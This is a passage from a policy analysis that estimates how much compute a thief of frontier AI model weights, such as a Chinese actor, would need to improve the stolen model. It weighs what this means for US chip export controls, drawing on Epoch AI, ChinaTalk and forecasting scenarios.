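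Smuggling may have supplied more than ChinaTalk thinks. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). At the upper end, most of the compute inside China would have been smuggled. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips.

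The compute gap is probably growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected similar growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China is likely to supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

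Total compute is also a poor guide to how large a single training job can be. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with two million H100-equivalents each. One has about 300,000 of the newest chips in a few well-connected data centres and can run tens of thousands of them in sync on one job. The other has perhaps 50,000 of the newest chips and makes up the rest of its total with many weaker ones. China is closer to the second. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

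The reference thief's cluster of 20,000 H100s is less than 1% of China's estimated compute, so a government that made the project a priority could assign far more. A cluster of 200,000 would use about 7% of the national total. A company acting alone might struggle to get even 20,000, since the large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s.

### The cost of the next step

The time a training run takes depends on the FLOP it needs and on the number, speed and utilization of the chips. A thief who steals the weights gets the results of the developer's earlier training, but needs as much compute as the developer to do the same further training. If both use the same methods and achieve the same utilization, their training times differ only because of the number and speed of their chips.

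Suppose the developer used 10²⁵ FLOP on RL and the next improvement requires ten times as much in total. Whoever makes that improvement needs another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10% utilization, this takes about 527 days on the thief's 20,000 chips and about 26 days on 400,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The table compares the main ways of extending the reference model on two cluster sizes. Its figures are based on assumed utilization of 30% for next-token training and fine-tuning, and 10% for RL.

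| Way of extending the model | Compute | 20,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 16 billion tokens | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP | 80 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Continue pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 35 days | 3.5 days |
| Double the total RL | 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days | 6 days |
| Raise the total RL tenfold | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 527 days | 53 days |
| Double the model's size, train on 10 trillion tokens and repeat the RL | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 187 days | 19 days |
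| Train a student of equal size on the model's probabilities for 56 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 260 days | 26 days |
| Pre-train a new model with twice the active parameters on 56 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 390 days | 39 days |
| Pre-train a new model with ten times the original compute | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.3 years | 195 days |

The last column is optimistic because utilization tends to fall as clusters grow. The last two rows also leave out post-training, which a new model needs before it is useful. None of the options is certain to raise the model's score by 14 points, the gain that defines a next-generation model. Anyone who can run the model can fine-tune it, but a shortage of chips would slow the thief's larger projects, which take months or years on 20,000 chips and days or weeks on 200,000.

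The delay matters because the developer keeps working. On the present trend, the frontier gains about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 527 days, but only two in 53 days. The thief with 20,000 chips would have to gain 20 points from the 527-day run just to match the frontier by the end. A thief with ten times as many chips could finish the same run in 53 days and then try something else.

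However, total compute overstates the developer's advantage in any single training run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and final training runs took only 9.6% of its research and development compute spending in 2024. If that share held in 2025, final runs would have used an average of about 84,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half the size of the larger cluster in the table and four times the size of the thief's cluster, whereas OpenAI's total compute is 87 times the size of the thief's cluster.

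The comparison is rough because it combines data from two years and treats spending as a measure of compute. A developer can also move chips from other work when a run is urgent, which a thief with no other chips cannot do. Still, a government that puts 200,000 chips into one project could match the size of a leading laboratory's training runs with far less total compute.

### Paying for experiments

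The times in the table assume that every run succeeds and that the thief already knows how to set it up. Developers use most of their research compute to learn how to make runs succeed. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that for each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other research computing, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. If the thief's experiments took as much chip time relative to the final run, the 527-day RL project would take 15 years at OpenAI's ratio and more than six years at MiniMax's. On 200,000 chips, it would take eight months to a year and a half.

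Denain and Wu give several reasons why a company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, and competitors can study a released model's behaviour and train on its outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. These advantages should raise the share of spending that goes to final training runs at such companies.

Their evidence for this is weak. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai has nearly the same share as OpenAI. MiniMax's share also depends on an uncertain estimate for Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training, the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, but that is too low because the researchers could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. With only three companies and wide error bars, the differences may mean very little.

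The ratios would not apply directly to a thief even if they were exact. They describe a company's whole research budget, but a thief with a single goal can skip much of that work and doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind the current model.

The thief loses that advantage when building the next model. A company that is catching up can copy whatever worked for the leader, but the only developer ahead of a thief with a frontier model is the one it stole from, whose newer methods may be secret. Using as much compute for experiments as for the final training run would raise the 527 days to nearly three years. That much experimentation is modest by the standards of the companies in the study, though a thief who uses only published methods might need less.

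Not all experiments need the same chips as a final run. A team can test many ideas on small models, which run well on a few hundred chips in separate places. Full-scale tests are harder to avoid for RL methods, because short runs can favour the wrong one.

### Two effects of more reinforcement learning

As RL makes up a larger share of training, the next improvement takes more compute for both the thief and the original developer, but whoever has more chips can supply it more easily. If the stolen model has already had 10²⁶ FLOP of RL, a tenfold increase takes another 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take about 14 years on 20,000 chips, about a year and a half on 200,000, and about two months on all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. As the returns from each doubling shrink, a thief with few chips runs out of useful improvements sooner.

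But a finished model also includes its developer's RL, so the more RL it has had, the more chip time a thief saves. When RL took a tenth as much compute as pre-training, stealing the reference model saved 195 days of pre-training and 58 days of RL on the smaller cluster. If RL takes as many FLOP as pre-training, the RL saving rises to 585 days, for a total of 780.

RL also makes better use of chips that the controls have allowed into China. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. ChinaTalk counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow, but says they are arguably better than H100s at running models. The tests described earlier suggest that, for generating rollouts, these H20s could replace about 1.4 million H100s at best and 260,000 on tasks with many turns. The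 reference thief could replace all 15,000 of its generating chips with between 1% and 6% of China's H20s.

Huawei's newest chips are similar. The Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, using Chinese and smuggled memory. They should suit generation better than pre-training. However, Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and mixing chips from different makers can make RL unstable. The thief would still need several thousand fast, well-connected chips for the training part.

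Which effect is stronger depends on what the thief takes and how often. The next table assumes 20,000 chips and a model whose RL took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Theft | Chip time avoided | What the thief still has to train |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, once | 195 days | 585 days of RL to match the finished model |
| Finished model, once | 780 days | every later improvement |
| Finished model, every generation | 780 days for the first model, plus the training of each new one | little, if each theft comes soon enough |

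Chip controls are most effective against a thief who has only the base model, because that thief must still do the reinforcement learning and lacks the chips to do it quickly. A thief with a single finished model can use it immediately but needs even more chips to improve it. If the thief can keep stealing finished models, limits on training compute do very little, because the developer does the training for each new one. The controls then mainly limit how many copies of the model the thief can run.

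Repeated theft may not be realistic. Banerjee notes that a developer would probably tighten its security after a theft, so the attacker might have "one chance", though he would not be surprised if there were many. Even if a thief took the developer's best model once a year, the stolen copy would be up to date at first, a year behind just before the next theft, and six months behind on average. That is hardly better than what anyone can download for free.

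### Theft compared with waiting for open models

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January. The average gap was eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the longer-term rate of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal nearly seven months rather than four, so the frontier may have moved faster than usual during that period.

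The gap may have grown since then. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and blames export controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation. On the long-term trend, a lead of four to nine months equals about 5 to 10 points. A thief gains roughly this much by stealing the best released model instead of downloading the best open one, which is less than the 14 points between one generation and the next.

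If the stolen model never improves, open models should match it in four to nine months. With 20,000 chips, the thief has time for two to four of the 58-day RL runs before then, but not for a tenfold increase in RL or a new model with twice the active parameters. With 200,000 chips, most of the projects in the earlier table would fit in that time. Banerjee similarly argues that frontier weights have little extra monetary value if open models are only a couple of months behind.

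An unreleased model could be worth more to a thief. If the developer is using it internally several months before launch, those months add to the thief's lead, and the theft may become public later or not at all. The gap on general tests may also understate the gap on the task the thief cares about.

Many of the best open models come from Chinese developers, who would train more slowly if tighter controls left them with fewer chips. The gap between open and closed models would then grow, which would make theft more attractive. But the same shortage would make it harder for a Chinese thief to build anything better from the stolen weights.

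Distillation partly shows what happens when a rival gains knowledge but not chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States' sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover roughly half of this by distilling American models (cited in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). If the estimate is right, a theft could close the remaining six or seven months at once, but the gap would then start to reopen as long as the difference in compute remained. The estimate relies on trends in a single index, so its exact figures deserve little confidence.

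### Whether theft defeats the controls

The argument that theft largely defeats chip controls starts from what a thief can do with an unchanged copy of the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that stolen models might give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. He is most concerned that someone could use a dangerous model to do something terrible. The stolen model would be no less useful for that if the developer had a better one a few months later. The thief needs enough chips to run the model, and no plausible export control would leave a major government with too few.

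This argument becomes stronger if a stolen model that speeds up AI research, as Banerjee describes, could also find more efficient training methods. The thief would then need fewer chips for the next step, and a control designed around today's methods would be less effective. This is a serious possibility because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result before.

One view is that chip export controls matter more after a theft, because compute is then the main difference left between the two sides. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that does AI research for a fictional American company called OpenBrain. China gives most of its chips to a single developer but still trails, because it has about 10% of the world's compute while American companies together have 70%.

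The scenario is fiction, but those shares are close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The figures count chips by location, so China's share leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Defenders of the controls make a similar argument that doesn't assume theft. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's shortage will worsen as its demand for computing grows, and opposes selling it large numbers of H200s. It estimates that three million H200s would provide more compute than China could produce for itself until at least 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable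 Pacing*, Qian quotes him and objects that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

Extending the earlier calculation of research speed-ups to both the thief and the developer shows how the research argument can support either side. Suppose half of the developer's time on a project goes to waiting for chips and half to other work, and the thief has a fifth as many chips:

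*Project time = (0.5 × developer's chips ÷ own chips) + (0.5 ÷ speed-up from AI)*

Without AI help, the developer takes 1 unit of time and the thief takes 2.5 + 0.5, or 3. If only the developer has a model that does the other work five times faster, the developer takes 0.6 units and is five times as fast as the thief. Stealing the model cuts the thief's time to 2.6 units, only 13% less than before, and the developer is still more than four times as fast.

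The AI researcher removes most of the work that doesn't depend on chips, so the thief spends nearly all of the remaining time waiting for chips. Doubling the thief's chips would then cut its time almost in half, from 2.6 to 1.35 units, a much larger gain than the stolen model provided. This supports the view that controls matter more after a theft.

If the stolen model also found a way to get the same results from a fifth of the experiments, the thief's time would fall to 0.6 units, matching the developer's time without that improvement. But the developer has the original model and could make the same discovery, probably sooner, which would keep it ahead.
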